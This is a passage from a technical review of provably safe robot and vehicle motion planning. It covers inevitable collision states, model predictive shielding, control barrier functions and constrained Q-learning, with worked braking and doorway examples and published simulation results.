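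| Braking during the step (m/s²) | Gap after the step (m) | Speed after the step (m/s) | Distance then needed to stop (m) | Can still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.825 | 1.50 | 1.125 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 1.375 | 0.945 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.850 | 1.30 | 0.845 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.856 | 1.25 | 0.781 | Yes |

### Inevitable collision states

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, named situations like the one at 0.825 m. In an inevitable collision state, every possible trajectory eventually leads to a collision. For an agent that can only brake, these are the states in which v²/(2b) is greater than d. An agent that can also turn may still be able to avoid the collision.

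The number of states from which a collision is inevitable grows quickly with speed. LaValle's example in *The region of inevitable collision* is a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. Braking at 8 m/s², it would need about 48 m to stop.

A planner could avoid the trap by permitting an action only if it causes no collision during the step and doesn't lead to an inevitable collision state. The next state then has at least one safe way forward, so taking a permitted action guarantees that another will be available at the next step. This property, which the one-step test lacks, is called recursive feasibility. It ensures that an agent that starts with a permitted action will always have one.

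Checking exactly whether a collision is inevitable is difficult because the planner would have to consider every course of action over an unlimited future, as well as the future movements of everyone nearby. It also can't consider each neighbour separately. A cyclist might be able to avoid a parked van by swerving left, or an oncoming car by swerving right, but be unable to avoid both when they are present together.

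The check can also rule out too much. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) point out in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* that the reachable set of an obstacle with unknown future movements eventually covers the whole space, so no trajectory is safe forever. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues (2010) found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a robot in a crowd would have to stop and wait too often, so they accept some probability of collision instead. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* achieves unlimited safety in two special cases but acknowledges that this isn't possible in general.

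Practical planners therefore use a simpler test and look for one safe way out, which is enough to show that a state is not an inevitable collision state.

### Keeping a backup manoeuvre available

A backup manoeuvre is a fixed safe behaviour, such as braking to a stop. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, uses one to check the actions proposed by a learned controller:

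1. Predict the state that the proposed action leads to.
2. From that state, simulate the backup manoeuvre for up to N steps.
3. If the agent reaches a state where it can remain safely, without a collision on the way, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup manoeuvre from the current state.

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the simulation succeeds from it. Step 4 is safe because the check at the previous time step already showed that the current state is recoverable. The agent only has to begin in a safe resting state. It doesn't have to complete the backup manoeuvre, because the learned controller takes over again as soon as one of its proposals passes.

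The last column of the table shows the result of this check for the wall. A planner that chooses from a list of actions can use the check to mask out those that fail. The list must include the first action of the backup manoeuvre, or the check could rule out every action on it even though the agent can still stop. With 80 candidate actions and six steps of braking, the check requires about 480 extra predictions, each a simple calculation.

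If N is too small, the check is still safe, but it rejects states from which the agent could have stopped given more time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) makes the same point for a shield that learns how the system moves. The shield requires the backup manoeuvre to succeed with at least a chosen probability, which determines the strength of the guarantee. N affects only the computing time and how restrictive the shield is.

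Bastani's proof assumes that the planner can predict the agent's movements exactly and has the correct positions of all obstacles. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. When other agents are moving, the planner also needs a forecast of their movements for the whole backup manoeuvre. For the agent approaching the wall, the forecast must cover 1.75 s instead of 0.25 s.

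The agent must also have somewhere safe to end up. In the pedestrian example, suppose the backup manoeuvre is to stand still and the pedestrian keeps walking straight ahead. Creep and stop fail the check because the pedestrian walks into the stationary agent. Sidestep passes because the pedestrian walks by with 0.25 m to spare. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to be a path it can repeat, such as a circle. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses safe periodic sets for this purpose.

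Braking whenever a proposal fails can block progress, since a robot may stop at an obstacle it could have driven around. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the automatic stop with a short search for the most rewarding actions that keep the agent in recoverable states. If the search finds nothing, the agent uses the original backup. Across 13 benchmarks, this version intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% higher returns after training. A one-step planner that scores every permitted action has part of this advantage, because it brakes only when braking scores best or nothing else passes.

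### Computing safe states in advance

Reachability analysis calculates beforehand which states have any safe way forward, without depending on a particular backup manoeuvre. One way to do this is to start with all collision-free states and repeatedly remove those from which every action leads to a collision or a removed state, until a round removes nothing.

For an agent driving at 1.5 m/s towards the wall, the first round removes all distances below 0.34 m. The next rounds raise the limit to 0.63, 0.84, 1.00, 1.09 and finally 1.125 m, the full stopping distance. The third round removes the state at 0.825 m. While the agent is driving, the planner only has to look up whether the next state is still in the set.

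This method excludes as few actions as possible because it considers every possible escape, but it has the same computational limit as the exact reachable sets of other agents. With 100 values per variable, the wall example has two variables and therefore 10,000 states. *Computation of avoidance regions for driver assistance systems* (2019) describes a car with four variables, which would give 100 million states, and two such cars would give 10¹⁶. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, avoid the errors that come from testing only a sample of the possible actions, but they demonstrate their algorithm in static surroundings.

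The planner also needs to have the layout in advance. Bastani points out that a new arrangement of obstacles requires either a new calculation or extra variables to describe it. The shielding library by Pranger and Könighofer can treat other agents as opponents that always make the worst choice. Its guarantee then covers anything those agents do within the model, which somebody still has to build.

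### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids both the simulated manoeuvre and the large table. It uses a safety measure h, such as the distance to an obstacle, which is zero or more in every safe state. In discrete time, an action is permitted if

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) h(now),

where λ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With λ = 0.2, a gap of 1 m may shrink to 0.8 m in one step and to 0.64 m in the next. The agent can approach the obstacle, but ever more slowly. With λ = 1, the condition only requires h to stay at zero or above, as in the one-step test.

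If h starts at zero or above and the agent satisfies the condition at every step, h never becomes negative. The planner needs only the current value of h and a one-step prediction for each action. But this works only if some action always satisfies the condition, which may not be true for an agent that brakes slowly.

In the wall example, let h be the distance to the wall and λ be 0.5, so each step must leave the agent at least half its current distance from the wall. From 1.2 m, the next state must be at least 0.6 m away. Keeping its speed takes the agent to 0.825 m, which passes. It may keep its speed once more and reach 0.45 m. The next state must then be at least 0.225 m from the wall, but full braking leaves only 0.106 m, so no action passes.

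A smaller λ slows the agent earlier but can fail in another way. With λ = 0.2, the agent at 1.2 m from the wall must still be at least 0.96 m away after the next step. Full braking leaves it 0.856 m away, so no action is permitted, even though continued full braking would stop the agent 7.5 cm from the wall. With λ = 0.08, an agent that never accelerates always has a permitted action, but it has to start slowing down about 4.7 m from the wall, roughly four times its stopping distance.

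The trouble arises because the condition lets the gap shrink by a fixed fraction at any speed, whereas the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Gadipudi and colleagues encountered this in the filter they used to train robot teams. Every safe state had a permitted action when the robots controlled their velocity directly. But a robot that controlled only its acceleration might have no permitted action while coasting towards an obstacle, so the filter had to allow violations and penalize them.

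The problem disappears in the wall example if the safety measure includes the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b).

At 1.2 m and 1.5 m/s, h is 0.075 m. Full braking leaves h unchanged, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Full braking therefore satisfies the condition for any λ. The agent has to brake at 0.79 m/s² or more with λ = 1, and at 0.89 m/s² or more with λ = 0.5. λ now affects how early the agent brakes but not whether it can stop.

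Nobody has such a simple formula for how close a walking robot is to falling. Ju and colleagues trained a network to predict whether their four-legged robot would stay up over the next several steps, then applied a barrier condition to that prediction. Predicting further ahead gave more warning, but it made the network harder to train and sometimes too cautious. A learned measure also doesn't guarantee that a permitted action exists.

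### One-step and backup-based barriers in traffic

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) tested how much this difference matters among many vehicles by comparing a one-step barrier with a backup-horizon control barrier function (BH-CBF). Its backup manoeuvre is full braking while steering along the planned route. The safety measure is the smallest margin to any other vehicle or lane edge until every vehicle has stopped. A separate measure for each pair of vehicles and each lane edge must satisfy the barrier condition.

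The proof of recursive feasibility works the same way as the wall example. If all vehicles carry out the backup manoeuvre for one step, the remaining manoeuvre is part of the one already checked, so its smallest margin can't be lower. Braking is therefore always permitted. The filter uses projection, so it doesn't jump straight to full braking.

Xu and colleagues simulated two real junctions in Aachen, a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12. The vehicles could brake at 6 m/s² and made a new decision every 0.1 s. To test the filters, the researchers took ten driving policies from an early stage of training, when they still collided often. They ran each policy for one minute at a time, three times on the map it had trained on and three times on the other, which gave 60 runs per filter. The table combines the results from both maps.

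| Filter | Collisions per km | Vehicles reaching their exit per second | Fallbacks to braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| One-step barrier, same vehicle shapes as BH-CBF | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Best one-step barrier from earlier work | 0.25 | 1.12 | – |
| Earlier backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 1.19 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
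| BH-CBF | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Only the filters that checked a backup manoeuvre avoided all collisions, and they did so on both known and unseen maps. BH-CBF and the one-step barrier in the second row differ only in the barrier condition, so comparing them shows the effect of that condition. Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which no action satisfied the filter's constraints. A version of BH-CBF with simplified vehicle shapes also had no collisions, so the exact shapes don't explain the result.

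The safer filters also let more vehicles through, partly because after a collision, the simulation restarted the vehicle on another route, so it didn't reach its exit. Throughput was almost the same among the collision-free filters. Model predictive shielding matched BH-CBF on safety but fell back to full braking about 20 times as often. The earlier backup barrier lost its formal guarantee in 14 of the 60 runs, although no collision followed.

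With BH-CBF, changing λ from 0.1 to 1 caused no collisions. Only the strictest setting, 0.1, reduced throughput, from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles per second. The filter took 12.6 ms per step, compared with 8.0 ms for the one-step barrier.

The researchers also used the barrier conditions as training rewards, then tested the fully trained policies without a filter. For comparison, they trained other policies with a common reward based on the time to collision. They reported the results separately for known and unseen maps.

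| Safety reward during training | Collisions per km, known map | Collisions per km, unseen map | Exits per second, known map | Exits per second, unseen map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| BH-CBF | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.91 |

Training with the backup barrier made the policies much safer on the training map and barely reduced throughput. On the unseen map, they still collided more than once every two kilometres, so training with the barrier did not remove the need to check it while driving.

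Further training with the filter on reduced the ten early policies' collision rate from 0.89 to 0.04 per km when they drove without it. No collisions occurred during this training. The filter changed 13.7% of the policies' actions before the training and 6.1% after it.

Finally, Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles on the roundabout with simulated ones that used the retrained policies and the filter. The simulated vehicles had no collisions in 115 km of driving, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s. Most of the saving came from entering the roundabout sooner. When the next circulating vehicle was 3.89 s away, human drivers entered ahead of it half the time. For the simulated vehicles, the corresponding gap was 1.39 s.

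This doesn't show that the policies drive better than people. Every simulated vehicle received the exact positions, speeds and routes of the others without delay, and the filter ignored the right of way. In one case, a circulating vehicle had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in. The ride was also rougher, with a typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about four times that of human drivers.

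The absence of collisions is less surprising because the simulator moved the vehicles by the same equations that the proof uses. The proof covers only the ends of the 0.1 s steps. The simulation included no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work. The study's strongest evidence is that the one-step barriers failed even under these favourable conditions.

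### When no action is permitted

A recursively feasible planner can still run out of permitted actions if its assumptions fail. For example, a pedestrian who changes direction can invalidate a backup manoeuvre that passed the safety check a moment earlier. If every action now fails the check, the planner needs a rule for choosing among them.

A common rule is to brake. In model predictive shielding, braking is safe because the planner has already checked it from the current state. If every check has failed, an emergency stop has no such guarantee, but it may still be the best choice because it usually reduces the speed of any impact.

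Another rule is to choose the action that violates the constraints least, as ORCA does when its half-planes have no point in common. The result depends on how the planner measures a violation. At 0.825 m from the wall, a collision is certain whether the robot brakes fully or keeps its speed. Pranger and Könighofer's lowest-risk fallback would therefore permit both, and a learned controller might keep its speed. If the measure included impact speed, the planner would brake, which reduces the energy of the collision to about a quarter.

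### Being at rest when hit

Bouraine and colleagues accept that some collisions are unavoidable and guarantee only that the robot will be at rest if one happens. They call this passive safety. A state fails this test only if every braking manoeuvre leads to a collision before the robot has stopped.

This makes worst-case forecasts usable, because the planner only has to rule out a collision until the agent stops, and no gap could rule one out forever. Suppose the agent from the wall example faces a person who may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s. The agent travels 1.5 m in the 1.75 s it takes to hold its speed for one step and then brake to a stop. The person can travel up to 2.625 m in that time. A gap of about 4.1 m is therefore enough to prevent a collision before the agent stops, whichever way the person walks.

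Bouraine and colleagues built this test into a one-step planner called PassAvoid. It treats every point at the edge of the robot's view as something that might start moving towards the robot. For each candidate action, it checks that the robot can complete the step without a collision and then brake to a stop. The candidates always include the start of a braking manoeuvre that has already passed the check, so at least one action is always permitted.

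In one simulation, the robot was trapped between a fixed object and an approaching one. The robot slowed down, reversed, stopped next to the fixed object and was hit after seven seconds. In another, 22 objects moved through the space without reacting to anything, and the robot was at rest whenever a collision occurred. If every moving object followed the same rule of being at rest at the time of any collision, there would be no collisions, because a collision needs at least one moving object.

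A robot that stands still always counts as passively safe, even on a level crossing. Bouraine and colleagues acknowledge that this standard can be too limited and that PassAvoid, because it plans only the next step, sometimes ends up in collisions it could have avoided. They mention a stricter standard, passive friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave others enough time to stop or go around it.

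To meet that standard, the planner needs estimates of how quickly other agents react and how hard they can brake. A cyclist travelling at 5 m/s who takes one second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 9.2 m to stop. A robot that comes to rest 5 m in front of the cyclist is passively safe, but the cyclist can't stop in time.

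## How leaf values should reflect the constraint

The agent uses leaf values to choose among the actions in the permitted set. Designers usually obtain these values by training. If the agent was free to take unsafe actions during that training, the values include returns that a constrained agent can never collect. The planner then steers toward states that are valuable only to an agent that can take unsafe actions.

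### Applying the mask too late

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two branches. The upper branch leads to a fork, where one path returns 3 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other is safe and returns 1. The lower branch is safe throughout and returns 2. The table leaves out the discount.

| When the constraint applies | Learned value, upper branch | Learned value, lower branch | Return collected |
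|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 2 | 3, through the unsafe state |
| Only when the agent acts | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| When it learns and when it acts | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that applies the mask only when it acts takes the upper branch because that branch has a learned value of 3. At the fork, the mask removes the unsafe path, so the agent receives only 1. It never does anything unsafe, but it receives half of what it could have.

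Kalweit and colleagues prove that applying the constraint only at decision time, after ordinary learning, does not guarantee the best safe behaviour. The example is their proof, since one counterexample is enough to disprove such a guarantee.

Their remedy changes one term in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value Q(s,a) for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from s to s′, the algorithm moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards a target. The ordinary target is

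R(s,a) + γ × (the highest Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′ in A(s′)).

Constrained Q-learning takes the maximum over the permitted actions only:

R(s,a) + γ × (the highest Q(s′,a′) over the actions a′ in A_safe(s′)).

In the example, the value of the fork drops from 3 to 1, and the lower value spreads back to the first decision. For a planner that uses state values, the corresponding equation is

V_safe(s) = the highest R(s,a) + γV_safe(s′) over the actions a in A_safe(s).

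V_safe is the constrained value, the return available to an agent that will obey the constraint at every later step. Bertsekas writes the equation for the optimal value in the same form, with the choice limited to allowed controls. He also lists ignoring some constraints as a way to make the leaf values easier to compute. This shortcut is reasonable when the constraint rarely changes what the agent would do, but it can lead to poor choices when the best unconstrained route includes a forbidden action.

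### An agent that waits at a blocked doorway

The error can also stop an agent altogether. Suppose a person stands in a doorway and doesn't move. The agent's goal is five steps away through the doorway and ten steps away by another route. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step.

Values learned without the constraint don't account for the person, so the agent walks three steps to the doorway, where the mask removes the step that would cause a collision. The unconstrained values are still computed as if the agent could reach the goal in two steps, so standing still scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, while stepping back scores 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66. The agent therefore stands still at this and every later step.

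The constrained value of this spot is 0.9¹³ = 0.25, because the agent has to walk three steps back and then take the ten-step detour. With constrained values, stepping back scores 0.25 and standing still scores 0.23, so the agent turns back. An agent with these values wouldn't have gone to the doorway, because at the start, the first step towards it leads to a state worth 0.31, while the first step of the detour leads to one worth 0.39.

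A real person may move on after a while. The correct value then lies between the two figures and depends on how long people usually stand in doorways. An agent trained with the constraint on can learn this value from experience, but one that walked through people during training has no data on waiting for them.

### Faster learning and the motorway test

Kalweit and colleagues compared constrained Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning that received an infinitely large penalty for entering an unsafe state. Both methods lead to the right answer, but the penalised learner has to discover the unsafe paths by trying them. In versions of the branching example, constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples with one tempting unsafe branch and up to 90% fewer with ten.

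They also tested lane changes on a simulated motorway with 20 to 80 vehicles. The agent could keep its lane, move left or move right, while a separate controller handled its speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The reward was highest when the agent drove at its desired speed. Three rules restricted its choices:

- A lane change had to be safe according to a forecast of the traffic.
- The agent had to keep right when there was enough room, as German traffic law requires.
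- It could change lanes at most twice in 10 s.

All the agents learned from the same 500,000 steps of random driving. The agent that learned with the rules drove close to its desired speed and never broke any of them. The agent that applied the rules only when acting never changed lanes in any of its ten training runs. Kalweit and colleagues also tried two methods that used penalties for the keep-right and comfort rules, with 50 settings of each. The resulting agents either drove fast but often broke the rules, or broke few rules but drove slowly.

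This is strong evidence for learning with the mask, but it does not show what a collision rule does by itself. The limit on lane changes may well have caused the second agent's paralysis, because it counts the lane changes that the learned policy would make over the next 10 s. A policy that learned without the limit may change lanes so often that any first lane change would break it.

Constrained Q-learning can also use old recordings, because the mask affects only the maximum in the target. Kalweit and colleagues trained another agent on about 20,000 steps of human driving on German motorways. In simulations with 20 to 40 vehicles, it did as well as the agent trained in the simulator, but it did worse with 50 or more. A designer who changes the constraint can recompute the values from the same recordings if they contain enough examples of the actions now permitted.

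### Learning inside the filter

A designer can also leave the learning algorithm unchanged and pass every action through the safety filter before the agent takes it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a policy is optimal in the filtered world and the agent keeps using the same filter after training, it achieves the same long-run return as the best policy that never violates the constraint.

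The filter leaves every permitted action unchanged and replaces every other action with a permitted one. In the filtered world, the agent can therefore carry out all the permitted actions and no others, so the best return in that world is the constrained value.

The proof requires a filter that intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. It also assumes that training starts inside that set, that the learning algorithm converges, and that the way the world behaves doesn't change. A crowd can violate the last assumption, because people may move differently as they get used to a robot.

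In the experiments, a simulated car drove to a goal among four pillars or circled inside a square wall. With a filter that simulated a backup manoeuvre before allowing each action, the car had no safety violations during training. Its final returns matched or exceeded those of a learner without a filter. It also learned faster on the circular course, probably because the fastest driving takes the car close to the wall and the filter prevented many crashes. Nothing else moved in these tests, so they provide little evidence about crowds.

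The theorem also narrows the earlier warning about naive records, which pair the proposed action with the result of the corrected one. Such a record is misleading if the designer later switches the filter off, as the robot teams trained by Gadipudi and colleagues showed. If the filter stays on, proposing *forward* leads to stopping, so the record is accurate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, accordingly calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. The policy then learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

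Even an accurate record can be a poor basis for learning. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that many unsafe proposals can lead to the same corrected action. The learner then gets little information about which way to change its proposals, and its value estimates may become biased. A one-step planner largely avoids this problem because it learns V(s), the value of a state, which does not depend on the proposed action. The planner only has to drive under its own mask during training and record the resulting states and rewards.

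The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which is rarely available. *FAITH* (2026) also trains a policy on the filtered world, without a safety term in the task reward, but its learned filter only approximates the ideal one. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover the controller the robot finally uses.

### Values that are too low

If the constraint was stricter in training than it is in use, the learned values are too low. Suppose the person now stands beside the doorway, and the agent can pass with a clearance of 0.3 m. The filter used in training required 0.5 m, but the one on the robot requires only 0.1 m. The values were learned as if the doorway were closed, so the agent takes the ten-step detour, although its permitted set allows the five-step route through the doorway.

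A poor forecast has the same effect. If forecast errors forced the training filter to keep a wide margin, the values reflect that margin. If a designer later installs a better forecaster, the filter will permit more actions, but the agent may not use them until its values are retrained.

An agent that keeps learning tends to correct values that are too high, because it walks to the doorway, fails to get through and lowers the value of going there. Values that are too low can persist, because the agent never goes to the doorway to find out that it is open. A designer who doesn't know how strict the final filter will be therefore has some reason to train with the looser version, as long as the agent keeps learning under the final one.

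Neither error can make the planner choose an action outside its permitted set. But if the mask checks only the next step, values that are too high are more dangerous, because they can draw the agent towards inevitable collision states, as a high value for speed would draw it towards the wall in the braking example. With a recursively feasible mask, both errors delay the agent without making it unsafe.

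### States that the training data did not cover

A value network returns a number for any state, even one unlike those in its training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem for a network that evaluates the safety of actions. In its example, a robot arm handles a bag, and the training data comes from a cautious policy that might never grasp the bag. In use, the network has to evaluate dragging the bag along the table, which hardly occurs in the data.

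Leaf values have a similar gap, because an agent that always trains under a mask collects no data about the states the mask keeps it from reaching. This does no harm if the planner applies the same mask first and scores only the actions that pass. If the planner later uses a looser mask, some of the newly permitted actions lead to states the network was not trained on, where its value estimates are unreliable.

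Choosing the action with the highest score favors guesses that are too high. Suppose 80 actions have the same true value, and the network's errors are independent with a typical size of 0.05. The highest of the 80 estimates will be about 0.12 too high on average. If the errors are larger for unfamiliar states, the chosen action is also more likely to lead to one of those states.

### Choosing the length of a step

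The one-step planner compares the values of states that lie one step away, so the length of the step determines how much those values differ. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) describes the difficulty of choosing this length in CADRL, which all three had helped to develop. If the step is too short, the predicted states are so close together that noise in the network hides the differences between their values. If it is too long, the planner has to assume that the other agents keep their velocity for a long time, although they will react to the agent.

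Suppose the goal is 5 s away and the discount is 0.9 per second. With steps of 1 s, moving towards the goal leads to a state worth 0.656, while standing still leads to one worth 0.590. The difference of 0.066 is easy to detect if the network's typical error is 0.01. With steps of 0.1 s, the values are 0.597 and 0.590, and the same error can easily reverse their order.

A shorter step makes a constant-velocity forecast more accurate, because the forecast's error grows with the square of time. Making the step ten times shorter makes the value differences about ten times smaller and the forecast error a hundred times smaller.

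Everett and colleagues report that CADRL's training did not converge if the step was too short or too long. They found by experiment that 1 s worked, and they acknowledge that this value has little theoretical basis. For their next system, they trained a network to output the action directly, so they no longer had to choose a step or predict the next state. However, that system does not produce the list of scored alternatives that makes masking easy.

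A planner with a hard constraint can also use different step lengths for the score and the safety check. It can score each velocity as if the agent would hold it for a second, but check clearance only over the tenth of a second before it chooses again, plus a backup manoeuvre. The longer scoring step makes the differences between the velocities' scores larger, while the safety check assumes constant velocity for less of the motion. The value network should be trained with the same arrangement, or its values will describe an agent that decides less often.

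### How much a wrong leaf value can cost

A standard result limits the damage from errors in the leaf values. Suppose that every leaf value is within ε of the true optimal value and that the forecast is exact. An agent that always takes the action with the highest one-step score then loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with the optimal return. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version.

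The planner multiplies each leaf value by γ, so an error of at most ε in a leaf value becomes an error of at most γε in an action's score. In the worst case, the chosen action scores γε too high and the best action scores γε too low, so the chosen action is at most 2γε worse than the best one. The agent can make a mistake of this size at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).

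For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.9, which guarantees almost nothing if the highest possible return is 1. To keep the loss below 0.1, every leaf value would have to be accurate to within about 0.006. Shorter steps weaken the limit further. With steps of 0.1 s and the same discount per second, γ is about 0.99 per step and the limit rises to 9.4.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also account for forecast errors. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the forecast assigns 5% of the probability to the wrong next states, the limit increases by another 0.9. For a search over H steps, the value error's contribution falls to 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ), which is 0.43 for two steps and 0.27 for three, but the forecast error's contribution grows.

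The loss is usually much smaller than the limit, because errors rarely combine in this way at every step. In *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control*, Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) derive tighter limits for systems with linear motion and quadratic costs, confirming that such general limits can be too cautious. The general formula is still useful for seeing what matters: the largest error in the values, how often the agent decides, and how far ahead it searches.

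Comparing returns doesn't show how often a policy collides, because a return reflects collisions only through the penalty the designer chose. With CADRL's penalty of 0.25, colliding on one journey in 25 adds an average penalty of at most 0.01 per journey. A policy could therefore have a return very close to optimal and still hit people regularly. Protection against collisions has to come from the permitted set, which excludes an action however wrong its leaf value is.

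Once a constraint applies, ε must measure the distance from the constrained value, because the derivation compares the chosen action with the best permitted action. Values that are perfectly accurate for the unconstrained problem can therefore have a large ε. At the blocked doorway, they are 0.56 too high, and the formula gives a useless limit of about 10.

Li and colleagues include the constraint in the optimal cost by making it infinite outside the allowed states. An inevitable collision state then has infinite cost, so any finite estimate of that cost has infinite error. The performance guarantee can therefore hold only for states from which the agent can remain safe, and only if the agent's mask keeps it in those states. This makes recursive feasibility a condition for the performance guarantee as well as the safety guarantee.

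### Using the value of a safe policy

A designer who can't compute the constrained optimum can use the value of a simpler policy that already obeys the constraint, such as always taking the clear route round. The agent can always get that value by following the simpler policy. Bertsekas calls this approach rollout and describes it as very reliable in practice.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if the leaf values are the exact values of some policy, choosing the action with the best one-step score in every state never does worse than that policy. This guarantee doesn't hold for an arbitrary estimate, even a fairly accurate one. Under a hard constraint, the guarantee also requires the policy's action to be permitted in every state.

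At the blocked doorway, the clear route has a value of 0.25, so the planner turns back. If the person leaves, a one-step planner with these values may still miss the shortcut, because its leaf values are based on taking the detour. The method therefore guarantees a minimum level of performance but can leave much room for improvement. Computing the values is also slow, because the planner has to simulate the policy from every predicted state. CADRL's first stage of training avoided that delay by fitting a network to ORCA-generated journeys, but this introduced approximation errors.

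### What a second step adds

The experiment by Chen, Hu and colleagues, in which simulated people ignored the robot, helps separate the effect of better leaf values from the effect of a longer search. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Planner | Collisions | Extra time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| SARL with a local map, straight-line forecast | 9% | 3.15 |
| Graph network, straight-line forecast | 4% | 2.35 |
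| Graph network, learned forecast, one step | 3% | 2.15 |
| Graph network, learned forecast, two steps | 2% | 1.86 |

SARL avoided nearly all collisions when the simulator supplied everyone's true next position. With a straight-line forecast, it collided in 9% of cases. The second planner used the same forecast but had a value network that represented how people affect one another. That change alone more than halved the collision rate. Adding a learned forecast and then a second lookahead step each reduced the rate by about one percentage point, which is within the variation between training runs.

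The two-step planner also used the longer search in training. It averaged the network's value for a state with the value the search found, then trained the network towards that average. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added the second step to the one-step planner only at decision time, the extra time fell from 2.15 to 2.06 s. Using two steps in training too reduced it to 1.86 s. About two-thirds of the reduction therefore came from training with the longer search, most likely because it produced better leaf values.

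The one-step planner chose badly in two scenes, which need different remedies. In the first, it chose a direction that led to an unavoidable collision a step later. A mask that checks only the next step would have allowed this action, but a check for a backup manoeuvre would have ruled it out.

In the second scene, the robot turned away from a goal with a person beside it. The leaf value should have included the reward for reaching the goal. No safety check would have helped, because the better action was already available and the planner ranked it too low.

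Chen, Hu and colleagues penalised collisions but did not forbid them. The table therefore shows how the quality of the values affects a planner that relies on them for safety. With a masked planner, more of the benefit of better values would probably be saved time.

### Check first, then trim

To limit computation in the two-step search, Chen, Hu and colleagues expanded only the two actions with the highest one-step scores. This shortcut is reasonable when collisions carry a penalty, but with a hard constraint, trimming the list before the safety check can discard every safe action.

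In the pedestrian example, suppose the agent has 80 velocities in 16 directions and that the leaf value measures only progress towards the goal. The three best actions are full speed straight ahead and full speed at 22.5° to either side. All three hit the pedestrian within the second. A planner that keeps only the top two or three actions and then applies the mask has no actions left, although turning by 45° at full speed would be safe.

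This is likely to happen because similar actions lead to similar states. The highest-scoring actions tend to be similar, so whatever makes one unsafe often makes the others unsafe too. Values learned without the constraint make this worse by ranking the forbidden shortcut and everything near it highest.

The planner should therefore apply the safety mask before it trims the list of candidate actions. If the safety check takes little compute, the planner can check the whole list. If each check requires simulating a backup manoeuvre, the planner can check actions from the highest score down and stop once enough have passed. A search over several steps has to do this at every level, because a high-scoring action at a later step may also be unsafe.

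### Leaf values in constrained optimisers

Many robots use model predictive control, in which a numerical optimiser plans a short sequence of actions, the robot carries out the first, and the optimiser plans again. The optimiser can treat collision avoidance as a hard constraint over the planned steps. A terminal cost, added at the last predicted state, serves as the leaf value.

Brito, Everett and colleagues (2021), in *Where to go next*, trained a network to recommend a subgoal instead of a terminal value. The subgoal is no further away than the robot can travel within the planning horizon. The optimiser then finds a movement that brings the robot close to the subgoal without hitting the nearest agents. A bad subgoal can waste time but can't override the collision constraints. The team chose subgoals partly because a learned value may be unreliable in situations its training did not cover.

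The network trained with the optimiser running, so it learned which subgoals a constrained robot can use. This serves the same purpose as putting the mask into the value update. The guarantee against collisions still depends on the optimiser finding a solution and on the forecast of the other agents.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints*, extended the idea to crowded spaces with walls and other fixed obstacles. Early in training, their network often proposed goals that the robot couldn't reach. The optimiser then found no solution, journeys timed out, and the network received hardly any useful reward. They added a mask that removes unreachable goals during training. The optimiser was already enforcing the constraints, so the mask mainly helped by making learning possible.

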